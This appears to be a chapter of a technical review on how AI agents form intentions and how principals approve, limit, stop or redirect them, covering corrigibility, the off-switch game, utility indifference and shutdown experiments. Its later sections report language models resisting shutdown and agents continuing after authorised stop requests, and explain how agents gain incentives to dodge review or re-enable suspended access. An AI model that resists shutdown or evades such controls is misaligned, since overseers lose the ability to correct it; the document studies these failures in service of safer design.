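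Let *a* be the action that the agent took, and let O be a set of variables describing outcomes. Write EU(a) for the expected utility of *a*. Write EU(b, O as under a) for the expected utility of an alternative *b* if every variable in O still took the value it would have had under *a*. The agent intends to affect O, compared with a given set of alternatives, if there is a set O′ that includes all of O and meets two conditions:

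1. For at least one alternative *b*, EU(b, O′ as under a) ≥ EU(a).
2. For every smaller set O″ within O′, including the empty set, and every alternative *b*, EU(b, O″ as under a) < EU(a).

The second condition excludes variables that are not needed to remove the agent's reason for acting. The agent intends to *bring about* an outcome if it intends to affect the relevant variables, thinks *a* could lead to that outcome, and expects no other possible result of *a* for those variables to be better.

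In the original choice, the assistant booked the train, which had an expected utility of 130. The table shows what the alternatives would have been worth with different outcomes held fixed.

| Alternative | Nothing fixed | Punctuality as with the train | Fare as with the train |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bus | 120 | 0.95 × 200 − 20 = 170 | 0.70 × 200 − 60 = 80 |
| Flight | 78 | 0.95 × 200 − 120 = 70 | 0.99 × 200 − 60 = 138 |

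When the assistant books the train instead of the bus, it intends to affect punctuality. If the bus were as punctual as the train, it would score 170 and the assistant would have no reason to book the train. Since arriving on time is better than arriving late, the assistant intends a punctual arrival. It does not intend to affect the fare, and the extra £40 is a foreseen side effect, because the bus would still be worse if it cost £60 like the train.

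Compared with the flight, the result is reversed. The assistant chose the train because it was cheaper, and accepted a slightly higher risk of lateness as a side effect. If both alternatives are in the set, the assistant intends to affect both punctuality and the fare. This matches how people talk about reasons, but an investigator has to decide which alternatives are relevant before applying the definition.

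Ward, MacDermott and colleagues extended this approach in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024). Their definition allows an outcome to be guaranteed in only some of the situations that the agent considers possible, which shows more precisely when the outcome mattered to the decision. They also used it to infer the intentions of trained agents from behaviour, by changing whether an outcome was guaranteed and observing whether the agent acted differently. This method does not require finding a utility function inside the program.

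Cano Córdoba uses two measures of the evidence that an agent acting in an MDP intended some event. *Agency* is how much the agent could have influenced the event's probability:

agency = P_max − P_min

Here P_max and P_min are the highest and lowest probabilities that any policy could have given the event. The *intention quotient* shows where the agent's own policy, which gives the event probability P, falls in that range:

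intention quotient = (P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

For a punctual arrival, the three services give an agency of 0.99 − 0.70 = 0.29. The train has an intention quotient of (0.95 − 0.70) / 0.29, or about 0.86, so the assistant acted almost as if it wanted only to be on time. But both measures are 1 for the event of spending at least £50, because the assistant could have made this certain or impossible and made it certain by booking the train. By these measures, there is stronger evidence that the assistant wanted to spend money than that it wanted to arrive on time.

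One decision is therefore not enough to show whether an agent aimed at an outcome or only accepted it to get something else. Cano Córdoba's method generates variations on the original situation to collect more evidence. For example, an investigator could offer the assistant an equally punctual train for £30. If the assistant takes it, spending at least £50 was probably not the aim.

Intentions defined in these ways help explain an agent's choice, but they are less useful for predicting its next one than the intentions a BDI agent stores. Relative to taking the bus, the utility-based assistant that reserved the train intended to arrive on time, but it will still switch to the bus if the train fare rises enough. A single-minded BDI assistant's intention to take the train is also a rule for what it will do next.

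## Can the principal approve, stop or redirect the agent?

A BDI program has identifiable points at which the principal can approve a plan, impose a limit, stop the agent or change its goal, but programmers have to build each control and can get it wrong. A utility-based agent assigns a value to being stopped, as it does to any other event in its model, so it may have reason to avoid being stopped unless its designer removes that reason. A BDI agent that can search for its own plans may have the same problem.

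### Approving a plan

The principal's approval fits naturally between deliberation and the update of intentions in the BDI interpreter loop. At that point the assistant has chosen the train but not committed to it, so it can show the principal the choice and adopt it only if the principal agrees.

The principal doesn't learn much at this stage, because a BDI agent works out how to buy the ticket only when it reaches that step. "Go by train" might turn out to mean a £500 fare. The programmer can ask for approval later by adding a *test goal*, a step that checks whether the agent believes something:

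```
+!buy_ticket(train, City) : fare(train, City, Price)
    <- !request_approval(train, City, Price);
       ?approved(train, City, Price)[source(principal)];
       pay(Price).
```

The line that begins with "?" is the test. De Silva and colleagues explain that languages differ in what happens when a test fails. In 2APL the plan waits until the condition becomes true, so the assistant would do nothing until the principal answered. In Jason a failed test can trigger a plan to make the condition true, such as by asking another agent for information. Jason can also record the source of each belief, which lets the programmer accept approval only from the principal. The approval includes the price, so a principal who agrees to £60 has not authorised £75.

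An agent that asked for approval before every step would take up more of the principal's time than it saved. A sensible time for the agent to check whether it should ask is just before a step it cannot undo, such as a payment.

### Imposing a limit

A programmer can enforce a £100 limit by writing it into the context condition of every plan that pays for something. *The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) proposes a more general method, which stores obligations separately from beliefs, intentions and desires, all as if-then rules. The program starts with a set containing the agent's observations and adds the rules' conclusions one at a time. A rule can add its conclusion only if its condition is already in the set and the conclusion contradicts nothing there. A rule that runs early therefore blocks any later rule that conflicts with it. A planner then takes its goals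 from the finished set.

In one example, an agent intends to go to a conference, and a secretary has already booked an expensive flight. The agent is obliged not to spend too much on the conference and would like a good hotel. If the program applies obligations before desires, it adds the spending limit, infers that the hotel must be cheap, and blocks the desire for a good one. If it applies desires first, the agent chooses the good hotel.

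Beliefs always run first in the versions that Broersen and colleagues consider, because an agent whose desires overrode its beliefs would be prone to wishful thinking. The other three components can run in six possible orders. For example, the principal might announce a £100 limit after the assistant has formed the intention to book a £120 flight.

| Order after beliefs | New limit against existing intention | Limit against desire |
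| --- | --- | --- |
| Obligations, intentions, desires | Limit wins | Limit wins |
| Obligations, desires, intentions | Limit wins | Limit wins |
| Desires, obligations, intentions | Limit wins | Desire wins |
| Intentions, obligations, desires | Intention wins | Limit wins |
| Intentions, desires, obligations | Intention wins | Desire wins |
| Desires, intentions, obligations | Intention wins | Desire wins |

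*Beliefs, Obligations, Intentions, and Desires as Components in an Agent Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre, 2005) calls an agent "stable" if its intentions can override its obligations and desires. Stability is useful for the reasons Bratman gave, but it means that a new limit may not affect a decision the agent has already made. In the 2001 paper's example, someone intends to go to the cinema and then becomes obliged to visit their mother. They still go to the cinema unless they reconsider.

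Broersen and colleagues deliberately allow violations, partly because obligations can conflict, as honesty and politeness sometimes do. Their method therefore suits limits that the agent may exceed for the sake of something more important. A limit that the agent must never exceed is safer in the context conditions, where an engineer can prove that the agent stays within it.

The designer of a utility-based agent can also enforce a strict limit by removing forbidden actions before the agent compares the rest. A penalty is weaker. With no penalty, the flight is the best option if a punctual arrival is worth more than £1,500. Subtracting 30 points for any fare over £100 only raises that threshold to £2,250, so an assistant whose principal values a punctual arrival at £3,000 still books the flight.

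### Stopping the agent

A BDI program stops a task by removing the task's intention from its list of intentions. Jason has built-in actions for dropping, suspending and resuming intentions, and the programmer can connect these to messages from the principal. The interpreter reads new messages once per pass, so an action that has already started may finish before the stop takes effect.

To stop the agent, the program has to remove the goal as well as the plan. If the stop command only makes the plan to book a train fail, an assistant written in CAN or JACK will pursue the same goal by booking a flight.

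When an agent drops an intention, it also drops any clean-up steps that would have followed. If the assistant has reserved a seat and ordered a taxi, somebody still has to cancel both. JACK helps somewhat by letting the programmer specify that if one of a plan's parallel branches fails, the others may carry out clean-up steps before they end. John Thangarajah, James Harland and colleagues went further in *Aborting Tasks in BDI Agents* (2007). They let programmers attach an abort method to each plan, which the agent runs when it gives up the task, possibly at another agent's request. The agent also has to run the methods for a task and its subtasks in a suitable order.

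A stop command can leave part of the agent's work running. Jason lets a plan launch a subgoal as a separate intention that runs independently of the plan. If the trip plan launched a hotel search this way, dropping the trip would not stop the assistant from looking for a hotel.

Suspending an intention keeps the unfinished steps for later. Rao and Georgeff describe intentions that the agent can suspend until some condition occurs, such as a message that the principal has finished checking the itinerary. The seat reservation may have lapsed by then, so the agent should check the plan's conditions again before continuing.

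### Changing the goal

Suppose the principal decides at 9:00 to join the meeting by video, so getting to Manchester is no longer a goal. Of the three commitment strategies, only open-minded commitment responds to this change. Unless the principal also tells them to drop the intention, a blindly committed assistant still buys the ticket, and a single-minded one does too because the trip is still possible.

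An agent with a maintenance goal, which is a goal to keep some condition true, can undo a correction that the principal makes by hand. For example, if an assistant has the goal that its principal always holds a valid ticket, and the principal cancels the ticket, the assistant buys another. To prevent this, the principal has to remove the goal before cancelling the ticket.

Open-minded commitment makes the agent easy to redirect, but anyone who can change the agent's desires can redirect it, even by mistake. The programmer therefore needs to control who can change those desires, as with approvals.

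Some utility-based agents are even easier to redirect, such as a program that reads its utilities from a file and recalculates before every action. If the principal adds a free video call worth £150, the program chooses it over the train at the next calculation and has no earlier intention to drop. Problems begin when the agent's model includes that the principal might intervene, and some of the agent's actions affect how likely or effective that intervention is.

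### The value of being stopped

At the start of the booking problem, the utility-based assistant has an expected score of 128. Suppose the principal plans to review its work at noon, with a 10% chance of cancelling the task, and the assistant can book either before or after the review. If its utility function covers only fares and punctuality, a cancelled task scores 0. Waiting then has an expected score of 0.9 × 128 = 115.2, so the assistant books before the review.

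The assistant reaches this result because it treats the review as a risk to the trip, like a signal failure on the line. It does not need a survival instinct or a dislike of supervision. Stuart Russell summarizes the general point as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

The same reasoning applies to a change of goal. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) consider an agent that maximises a utility function U and learns that its programmers meant to give it a different function, U*. The agent judges the proposed correction by U, and a future in which it pursues U* usually scores badly on U, so by default it has an incentive to keep U even though it knows the programmers made a mistake. Soares and colleagues call an agent *corrigible* if it cooperates with such corrections.

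Penalising an agent for interference does not remove its incentive to interfere, because it can still gain from any form of interference that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare this to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. They would rather build an agent without that incentive.

### The off-switch game

If the principal cancels, the trip is probably not worth making, but the noon calculation ignores this information. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that takes it into account. The agent tries to maximise the principal's utility but is uncertain what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the principal decide.

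Suppose the travel assistant finds a non-refundable £50 ticket for a dinner after the meeting. It estimates a 60% chance that the principal would like to go. The dinner would then be worth £90 to them, for a net gain of 40. Otherwise the purchase wastes £50. Buying the ticket immediately is worth

0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 50 = 4.

If the assistant asks first and the principal always judges correctly, the principal approves a good purchase and vetoes a bad one. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 40 = 24. The assistant gains 20 by giving the principal a veto, even though it expects the principal to use it 40% of the time.

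Now suppose the principal makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the purchase is good or bad. Asking is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 40 − 0.4 × e × 50 = 24 − 44e.

| Principal's error rate | Value of asking | Value of buying immediately |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 24 | 4 |
| 10% | 19.6 | 4 |
| 25% | 13 | 4 |
| 45% | 4.2 | 4 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |

Asking stops being worthwhile when *e* reaches 20/44, or about 0.45. If answering also takes £8 worth of the principal's attention, that threshold falls to 12/44, or about 0.27.

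Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula for the incentive to wait:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here U is the action's unknown utility, E is the average over the agent's beliefs, and π(U) is the probability that the principal allows an action with that utility. The first term is the value of asking, and the second is the value of acting immediately or switching off, whichever is higher. If the principal is rational, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. This follows from the standard decision-theory result that free information never lowers the expected value of a choice.

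### Objections to relying on uncertainty

The incentive to ask shrinks as the agent becomes more confident. If the assistant is 95% sure that the principal wants to go to the dinner, buying the ticket immediately is worth 35.5 and asking is worth 38 − 40.5e, so asking is now worthwhile only if the principal is wrong less than about 6% of the time. An agent that is completely certain gains nothing by asking, and loses if the principal might decide wrongly. This is a serious problem if the agent's confidence is misplaced, because the principal needs the veto most in that case.

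An agent should not always defer to its principal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off. But whether the agent defers depends on its own estimate of the principal's competence, so an agent that underestimates its principal may wrongly refuse to let them switch it off.

In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making the agent more uncertain strengthened its incentive to wait for the principal's decision, but beyond a certain point made it less useful. The loss was greater when the agent had more actions to choose from. They acknowledge that their game has a single round and that the principal's decision is the agent's only source of information. If the assistant could learn about the dinner from the principal's calendar, it would have less reason to ask.

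Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) considers an agent that cannot always trust the principal to be rational. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the principal communicates a preference, which the agent uses to estimate the principal's utilities. If the principal is not fully rational, the agent keeps deferring only if it is uncertain about these utilities. The paper therefore warns against building such agents on machine-learning models that ignore uncertainty. Its example assumes that the principal and the agent both know the agent's initial beliefs, which the paper says is unlikely in practice.

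Soares and colleagues had already raised a more basic objection, that uncertainty makes an agent open to correction only on the questions its designers left open. Suppose programmers tell an agent to maximise people's "internal satisfaction" and let it learn what satisfies them. The agent would have an incentive to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would also resist attempts to stop it drugging people, because it is uncertain about what satisfies them but not about whether satisfaction is the right aim.

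### Making the agent indifferent

Another approach is to give the agent the same utility whether it is stopped or carries on. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a guard ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of misbehaviour. The guard offers little protection if the AI has an incentive to take control of the detonator, so Armstrong considers an AI that is indifferent to whether it is destroyed.

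Soares and colleagues describe a three-step model in which the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. One utility function, U_N, describes the normal task, and another, U_S, rewards shutting down. A simple design uses U_S if the button is pressed and U_N otherwise.

The two functions need careful balancing. Suppose the normal task is worth 128 to the travel assistant. If shutting down is worth 100, the assistant gains 2.8 from every ten-percentage-point cut in the probability of a shutdown, so it has a reason to prevent one. If shutting down is worth 150, it gains 2.2 from every ten-percentage-point increase, so it has a reason to get itself shut down, perhaps by behaving badly.

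The remedy is to add a correction to U_S for each possible first action *a*:

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a]

With this correction, the agent expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button. It shuts down if someone presses it, and it will not spend any resources to make a press more or less likely.

Soares and colleagues identified several flaws in this design. One is that before the button is pressed, the agent behaves exactly like an ordinary agent that is certain nobody will press it, so it doesn't prepare to be stopped. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the principal will stop the assistant and cancel the trip, and the assistant can buy an ordinary ticket for £60 or a refundable one for £65. The refundable ticket is the better choice because it costs 0.7 × £65 = £45.50 on average. The indifferent assistant buys the ordinary ticket because it is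 £5 cheaper if the trip goes ahead.

The same flaw affects anything the agent builds. In Soares and colleagues' example, an agent writing software to control heavy machinery on a construction site would not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machinery respond to a shutdown command.

Indifference can also give the agent a reason to have the button pressed after bad news. Suppose the agent gets a utility of 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected utility is 5. If it builds a device that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility without a press is 10. The correction makes a press worth the same. The agent therefore expects 10 either way and builds the device, even though the device doesn't make heads more likely.

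Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the coin problem, but they saw no easy solution to the heavy machinery problem. They also noted that "shut down" is hard to define for an agent in the middle of a task. Halting machinery immediately may endanger people nearby, while dismantling everything safely could keep the agent running for days.

Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, argues for making shutdown the agent's goal. An agent that gained access to its own off switch would then use it, which would also warn its developers that it could escape their control. Soares and colleagues had objected that such an agent might manipulate people into switching it off, but Goldstein considers this problem less serious.

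### Incomplete preferences

Elliott Thornley proposes leaving a gap in the agent's preferences. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), he proved a theorem about agents that can influence whether someone presses their shutdown button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) lists the theorem's six conditions, including that the agent's preferences are transitive and do not depend on which other options are available, that the agent predicts its own later choices, and that it does not care in itself whether it has interfered with the button. Such an agent will reliably act to prevent a shutdown if it prefers what it expects without one to what it expects with one, and will act to cause a shutdown if it has the opposite preference.

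An agent that does neither must therefore have no preference between the two. Any small improvement to one side turns exact indifference into a preference, but a gap can remain after such an improvement, as in the coffee voucher example.

Thornley proposes training agents to have *preferences only between same-length trajectories*, or POST. A trajectory is the agent's whole history until it shuts down. Such an agent can prefer a cheap trip to an expensive one if it runs for the same length of time in both, but it has no preference between running until noon and running until evening.

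Suppose an action costs £5 and makes a shutdown at noon ten percentage points less likely. The ordinary utility-based assistant takes it, because 0.1 × 128 = 12.8 is more than 5. A POST assistant compares the results separately for each length of run. The action leaves it £5 worse off whether it shuts down at noon or runs until evening, so it has no reason to take it.

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley develops the idea and proves that POST and some further conditions lead to an agent that maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. Such an agent may buy the refundable ticket that the indifferent agent rejects. If it gives both lengths equal weight, saving £60 at noon outweighs paying an extra £5 in the evening. But because it ignores the probabilities, it makes the same choice even when the chance of being stopped is one in a thousand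 and the refund is worth about 6p on average.

Thornley, Alexander Roman and colleagues tried the approach in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024). They trained simple agents to collect coins in small grids, where an agent could choose between shorter and longer runs. They lowered the reward for each run length as an agent kept choosing it. The agents learned to collect coins effectively at each length and to choose between lengths at random. The problems were very small, and random choice may be harder for language models. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that leading models fail to sample properly even from relatively simple probability distributions. The same models can convert samples from one standard distribution to another, so supplying random numbers from outside might help.

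Thorstad questions whether an agent needs any of this. When he asks his dog to drop something unpleasant, it does, although it would otherwise prefer to eat it. The natural explanation is that the dog's preferences depend on whether he has asked. Similarly, an assistant could prefer to finish the booking unless its principal tells it to stop. Some versions of this reply reject Thornley's assumption that the agent does not mind interfering with the button. Thorstad also argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem make agents perform considerably worse, so designers should first establish how serious the problem is.

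It is also unclear whether the gaps would last. Katja Grace argues that agents have reason to remove inconsistencies that cause them losses, which suggests that further training could fill the gaps. Thornley proposes a rule for avoiding losses without filling them, but it would have to work for trained agents as well as ideal ones.

### How common is the incentive to avoid being stopped?

Many goals are easier to achieve if the agent keeps running, so many writers expect capable agents to avoid being stopped, whatever their goals. Thorstad objects that this argument is missing a step. An agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and staying on can serve one while hindering another. Predicting what the agent will do requires knowing all its goals and how it weighs them.

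*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, showed that in certain Markov decision processes, the best policy for most reward functions avoids shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a related objection, that this result is weak evidence of how a particular agent will behave because designers do not pick reward functions at random. But designers may still choose one that leaves out the value of being stopped, as in the noon review, and the agent then still has an incentive to avoid shutdown.

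Recent tests on language models give mixed results. Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who gave thirteen models maths problems and warned them partway through that continuing would lead to shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A Google DeepMind team found that clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in three leading models, which suggests that it was at least partly caused by confusion about the task.

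*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) used more realistic material, inserting shutdown requests into software tasks and recorded sessions with developers. None of the seven models complied in every scenario, and resistance reached about 12% for one model in one setting. Some agents confirmed that the request was authorised but continued anyway, explaining that they were prioritising unfinished work. This behaviour is harder to attribute to unclear instructions. It also shows that an agent can treat a stop as an obstacle without a BDI program or an explicit utility function.

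### Are BDI agents safer by design?

A BDI agent with a fixed plan library can only carry out the plans its programmers wrote. If none of those plans is for undoing an interruption, the agent cannot undo one, however firmly it is committed to its goal. The principal can also see the agent's goals and intentions and remove a particular one. Both are advantages, but the agent's inability to undo an interruption depends on the library being fixed.

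Suppose the principal suspends the assistant's access to the booking service. With a fixed plan library, the assistant finds no applicable plan and the goal fails. If programmers have added an open-ended planner, however, it treats an unmet precondition as something to achieve. If "access is on" is a precondition for buying a ticket, the planner will look for an action that turns access back on. An ordinary action description doesn't specify that only the principal should turn access on or off.

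Commitment can make this worse. A single-minded agent with more ways to reach a goal will find the goal impossible less often, so it will persist for longer. An open-minded agent would at least give up the goal if the principal removed the desire behind it.

Conversely, a utility-based agent may have no reason to avoid a stop if it doesn't look far ahead. Suppose an action costs 1 point now and raises the chance that the agent will still be running for its next task from 0.7 to 1. If the next task is worth 20 points, the action is worthwhile only when

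γ × 0.3 × 20 > 1,

which means a discount factor γ above about 0.17. An agent that considers only its immediate reward will not take the action. But such an agent is also bad at arranging a trip, because it pays for the ticket now and the benefit comes hours later.

How far an agent can search for ways to reach its goal therefore matters more than which design it uses. This includes how far ahead it looks, which actions it can combine, and whether its model represents the principal's controls as things it can change. Soares and colleagues similarly say that it is straightforward to make simple agents shut down at the press of a button, and that problems arise only when an agent can consider ways of interfering.

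A designer can limit the search in either design by removing actions that affect approval, access or interruption. The designer can easily miss one, because ordinary actions can affect these too. For example, the utility-based assistant avoided a possible cancellation at the noon review by booking early. A rule outside the search that blocks any payment before the review would prevent this, whether the assistant chose the ticket from a plan library or by calculating expected utility.

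## Where do agents built on language models fit?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses steps and calls tools to carry out a task. Most agents that now act for people work this way. They fit neither older design, because they keep no list of intentions and have no explicit utility function. The goal, the plan and much of what the agent takes to be true are passages in one growing text, which the model reads to choose each step. Such an agent can still behave consistently, so researchers have tested how well a utility function describes these models' choices and how firmly the agents keep to a goal.

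### A model and its harness

A language model takes a text and produces a continuation, so by itself it can recommend a train but cannot buy a ticket. According to van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, an agent consists of the model and a *harness*, ordinary code around the model that prepares its input, processes its answers and calls tools. For the trip to Manchester, the two might work together as follows:

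1. The harness assembles a text called the *context*. It contains the developer's standing instructions (the *system prompt*), the principal's request, descriptions of the tools, and a transcript of the task so far.
2. The model continues the text. It may write some reasoning about fares and then a tool call, such as a search for trains.
3. The harness checks the form of the call, runs it and adds the result to the transcript.
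4. The loop starts again with the longer text. It ends when the model writes a final answer instead of a tool call, or when the harness reaches a limit on steps, time or money.

*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) describes a widely used design called ReAct, in which the model alternates between written reasoning and tool calls. Each result can affect the reasoning that follows, and people can read the record and intervene. Without a limit, though, the loop can go on indefinitely.

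| | BDI program | Language-model agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief | An entry that the program updates | Statements in the context, and whatever the model learned in training |
| Goal | A stored condition or event | A sentence in the system prompt or the request |
| Plan | A recipe from the library | Steps that the model writes as it goes, if it writes any |
| Intention | A stack of partly finished plans | No separate record |
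| Commitment | A rule in the interpreter | The model's tendency to continue what it has started, and any rules in the harness |

When the operator cancels the 10:00 train, a BDI program replaces its old belief about the train with a new one. A language-model agent's context still contains the old timetable above the cancellation notice, and the model has to work out which is current. Models usually manage this, but no part of the program guarantees it. A long task can also outgrow the context, and then the harness has to shorten the transcript. The agent loses the principal's £100 limit if the summary omits it.

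The agent also has no separate test for success. A BDI agent with a declarative goal checks on each pass whether the goal condition holds, whereas this loop ends when the model writes that it has finished, even if the booking failed. However, the agent doesn't depend on a plan library, so it can combine a train to the port with a ferry to the island even if no programmer has written a plan for that journey.

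How language-model agents handle commitment is the least settled question. If the fare rises from £60 to £75 after the agent has reserved a seat on the train, the single-minded BDI assistant keeps the train and the utility-based assistant switches to the bus. In both cases, a programmer can point to the rule or the numbers responsible. The language-model agent has no comparable rule or numbers to look up. It might keep the train in one run and switch in the next, because the model usually picks its continuation at random from a range of likely ones.

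In Markov decision process terms, the language model is a policy and the state is the entire context. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, which are words or parts of words, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, so a tester cannot check every state the way one could for a small trip model.

Developers often train language models with rewards, including rewards learned from people's comparisons of model outputs. But a model can learn a policy from rewards without storing the reward function or calculating expected utilities when it acts. Researchers have to test experimentally whether it chooses *as if* it had a utility function.

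### Fitting a utility function to a model's answers

In the best-known experiment, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025, *Utility Engineering*) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed pairs of these to 23 language models and asked which outcome each model would prefer, allowing only the answer "A" or "B". They asked about each pair several times and in both orders, because a model may favour whichever option comes first.

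They then fitted a utility function that allows for inconsistent answers. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the model chooses A over B with probability

P(A over B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ²(A) + σ²(B)) ).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the gap between the averages into a probability. If A averages 1.0, B averages 0.4 and both variances are 0.25, the model should choose A about 80% of the time.

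In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. The fitted function also described the answers of larger models better than those of smaller ones.

Mazeika and colleagues found other signs of utility-like structure, all of them stronger in more capable models:

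- The utility of a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, came closer to the expected utility of its outcomes.
- In 20 two-step scenarios, the utility of a starting situation came closer to what one would calculate from where it was likely to lead. This effect disappeared when the experimenters made the transition probabilities unrealistic.
- A simple formula could recover the fitted utilities from the network's internal activity with increasing accuracy.

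They also asked the models open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, which is well above chance if there are many paintings. But in up to 40% of cases the model named something else, which a program that maximised the fitted function would never do.

Some of the fitted values were alarming. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, although no developer had chosen this rate. Mazeika and colleagues calculated it by fitting a curve of the form U(N) = a × ln(N) + b for N lives in each country, then finding how many lives in each had equal utility. If *a* is 1 for both countries, a difference of 2.3 in *b* gives a rate of ten to one. An error of only 0.7 in that difference would double or halve the rate, so the exact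 figure is less certain than the finding that the implied values differed between the countries.

Another of their results fits the standard utility-based design poorly. They asked models to choose between $1,000 immediately and a larger sum after 1 to 60 months. GPT-4o's answers followed a hyperbolic curve, which divides a reward by 1 + kt after a delay of t months, rather than multiplying it by a fixed γ for each month. If k is 0.1, an agent that discounts this way prefers $1,050 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12. A year later, it prefers the $1,000 immediately to the $1,050 in a month. An agent with a fixed γ would not reverse its choice.

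### Is the function more than a good fit?

It is easy to fit a utility function to past behaviour, as the one built for a twitching robot shows. The function becomes informative when it predicts choices that were not used to construct it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tests more recent models in this way.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the procedure with seven models and four subjects: religion, animals, countries and policy. Utilities fitted to some of each model's choices predicted the rest with an average accuracy of 94.4%. The lowest accuracy for any of the 28 combinations of model and subject was 88.9%. This is good evidence that the choices have an underlying order. The paper also tests behaviour, and concludes that these preferences can fail to become incentives. This cannot happen in a utility-based agent, because it selects actions using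 the same utilities that rank the outcomes.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) question how consistent language models' stated preferences are. They point out that a model that prefers A to B should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. For example, a model that chooses a quiet train over a cheap bus should still choose the train if the train becomes quieter.

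To test this, they took 100 statements from Mazeika and colleagues' set and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. They compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. This gave 3,000 combinations of an original statement and a comparison statement. The table shows the percentage of combinations in which the model's tendency to choose the original statement never fell as that statement became more attractive.

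| Model | Without reasoning first | With reasoning first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning before answering helped every model, and the smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it. The middle model had the best scores in both columns, so size alone did not make models more consistent. This conflicts with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that coherence grows with scale, though three related models are a small sample.

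The test is strict because even one small drop among the six steps means failure. If the steps were independent, a pass rate of 58.6% would mean that about 91% of individual steps went the right way, which is easier to reconcile with the high accuracy of fitted utilities. The test is also lenient, because a model passes if it rejects all seven versions at the same rate, even though it isn't responding to the improvements. Ajayi and colleagues add two trend measures to show what kind of failure produces a low score. They also used two other language models, one to write the versions and one to check their order, although people reviewed the set.

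Numerical judgements may be less consistent than choices between two options. Some agents estimate what their user wants by asking a language model how much the user would pay for something. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested six models on flights, apartments and hotels and found large, persistent inconsistencies. They conclude that no single utility function can faithfully summarise such judgements.

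For the travel assistant, a model might judge that the principal would pay £50 more for the train than for the bus, £30 more for the flight than for the train, and £120 more for the flight than for the bus. The first two figures add up to £80, so no utility function can reproduce all three. If the flight costs £100 more than the bus, the assistant's choice depends on which comparisons it asked the model to make. A designer can't get a dependable utility-based agent just by having a language model fill in the numbers.

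### Keeping to a goal over a long task

A model that answers a questionnaire consistently may still stray from a goal after hours of work. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, call this *goal drift*. They tested it in a simulated investment company, where the model managed a portfolio over a series of trading quarters. The system prompt gave the agent a goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Different stocks served each goal, so the agent had to choose between the two.

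In one set of runs, the agent received emails and news articles that favoured the other goal, such as complaints from people with a stake in the fund. None of these messages directly told it to change its goal. The drift score was

drift = φ_b − φ_e,

where φ_b is the share of the available money that went into stocks serving the assigned goal in an undisturbed run, and φ_e is the same share under pressure. If the pressure reduces the share from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. A negative result counts as zero.

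All four models drifted when the prompt only stated the goal. After 30 quarters, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling the agent that this was its only goal and that it should completely ignore the other one reduced drift significantly in every case. Some of the original drift may therefore have come from a reasonable reading of a vague instruction. An employee who received dozens of such emails might also wonder whether the company still wanted to put profit above everything else.

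In another experiment, the agent was told to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, and then to reduce emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, though in the hardest settings it sometimes failed to sell ones it already held. In general, the agents failed to sell wrong stocks they held more often than they bought new ones.

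When a temporary phase ends, a BDI interpreter returns to the next goal on its stack. A language-model agent has to detect that the phase is over and then act differently from every example in its own transcript.

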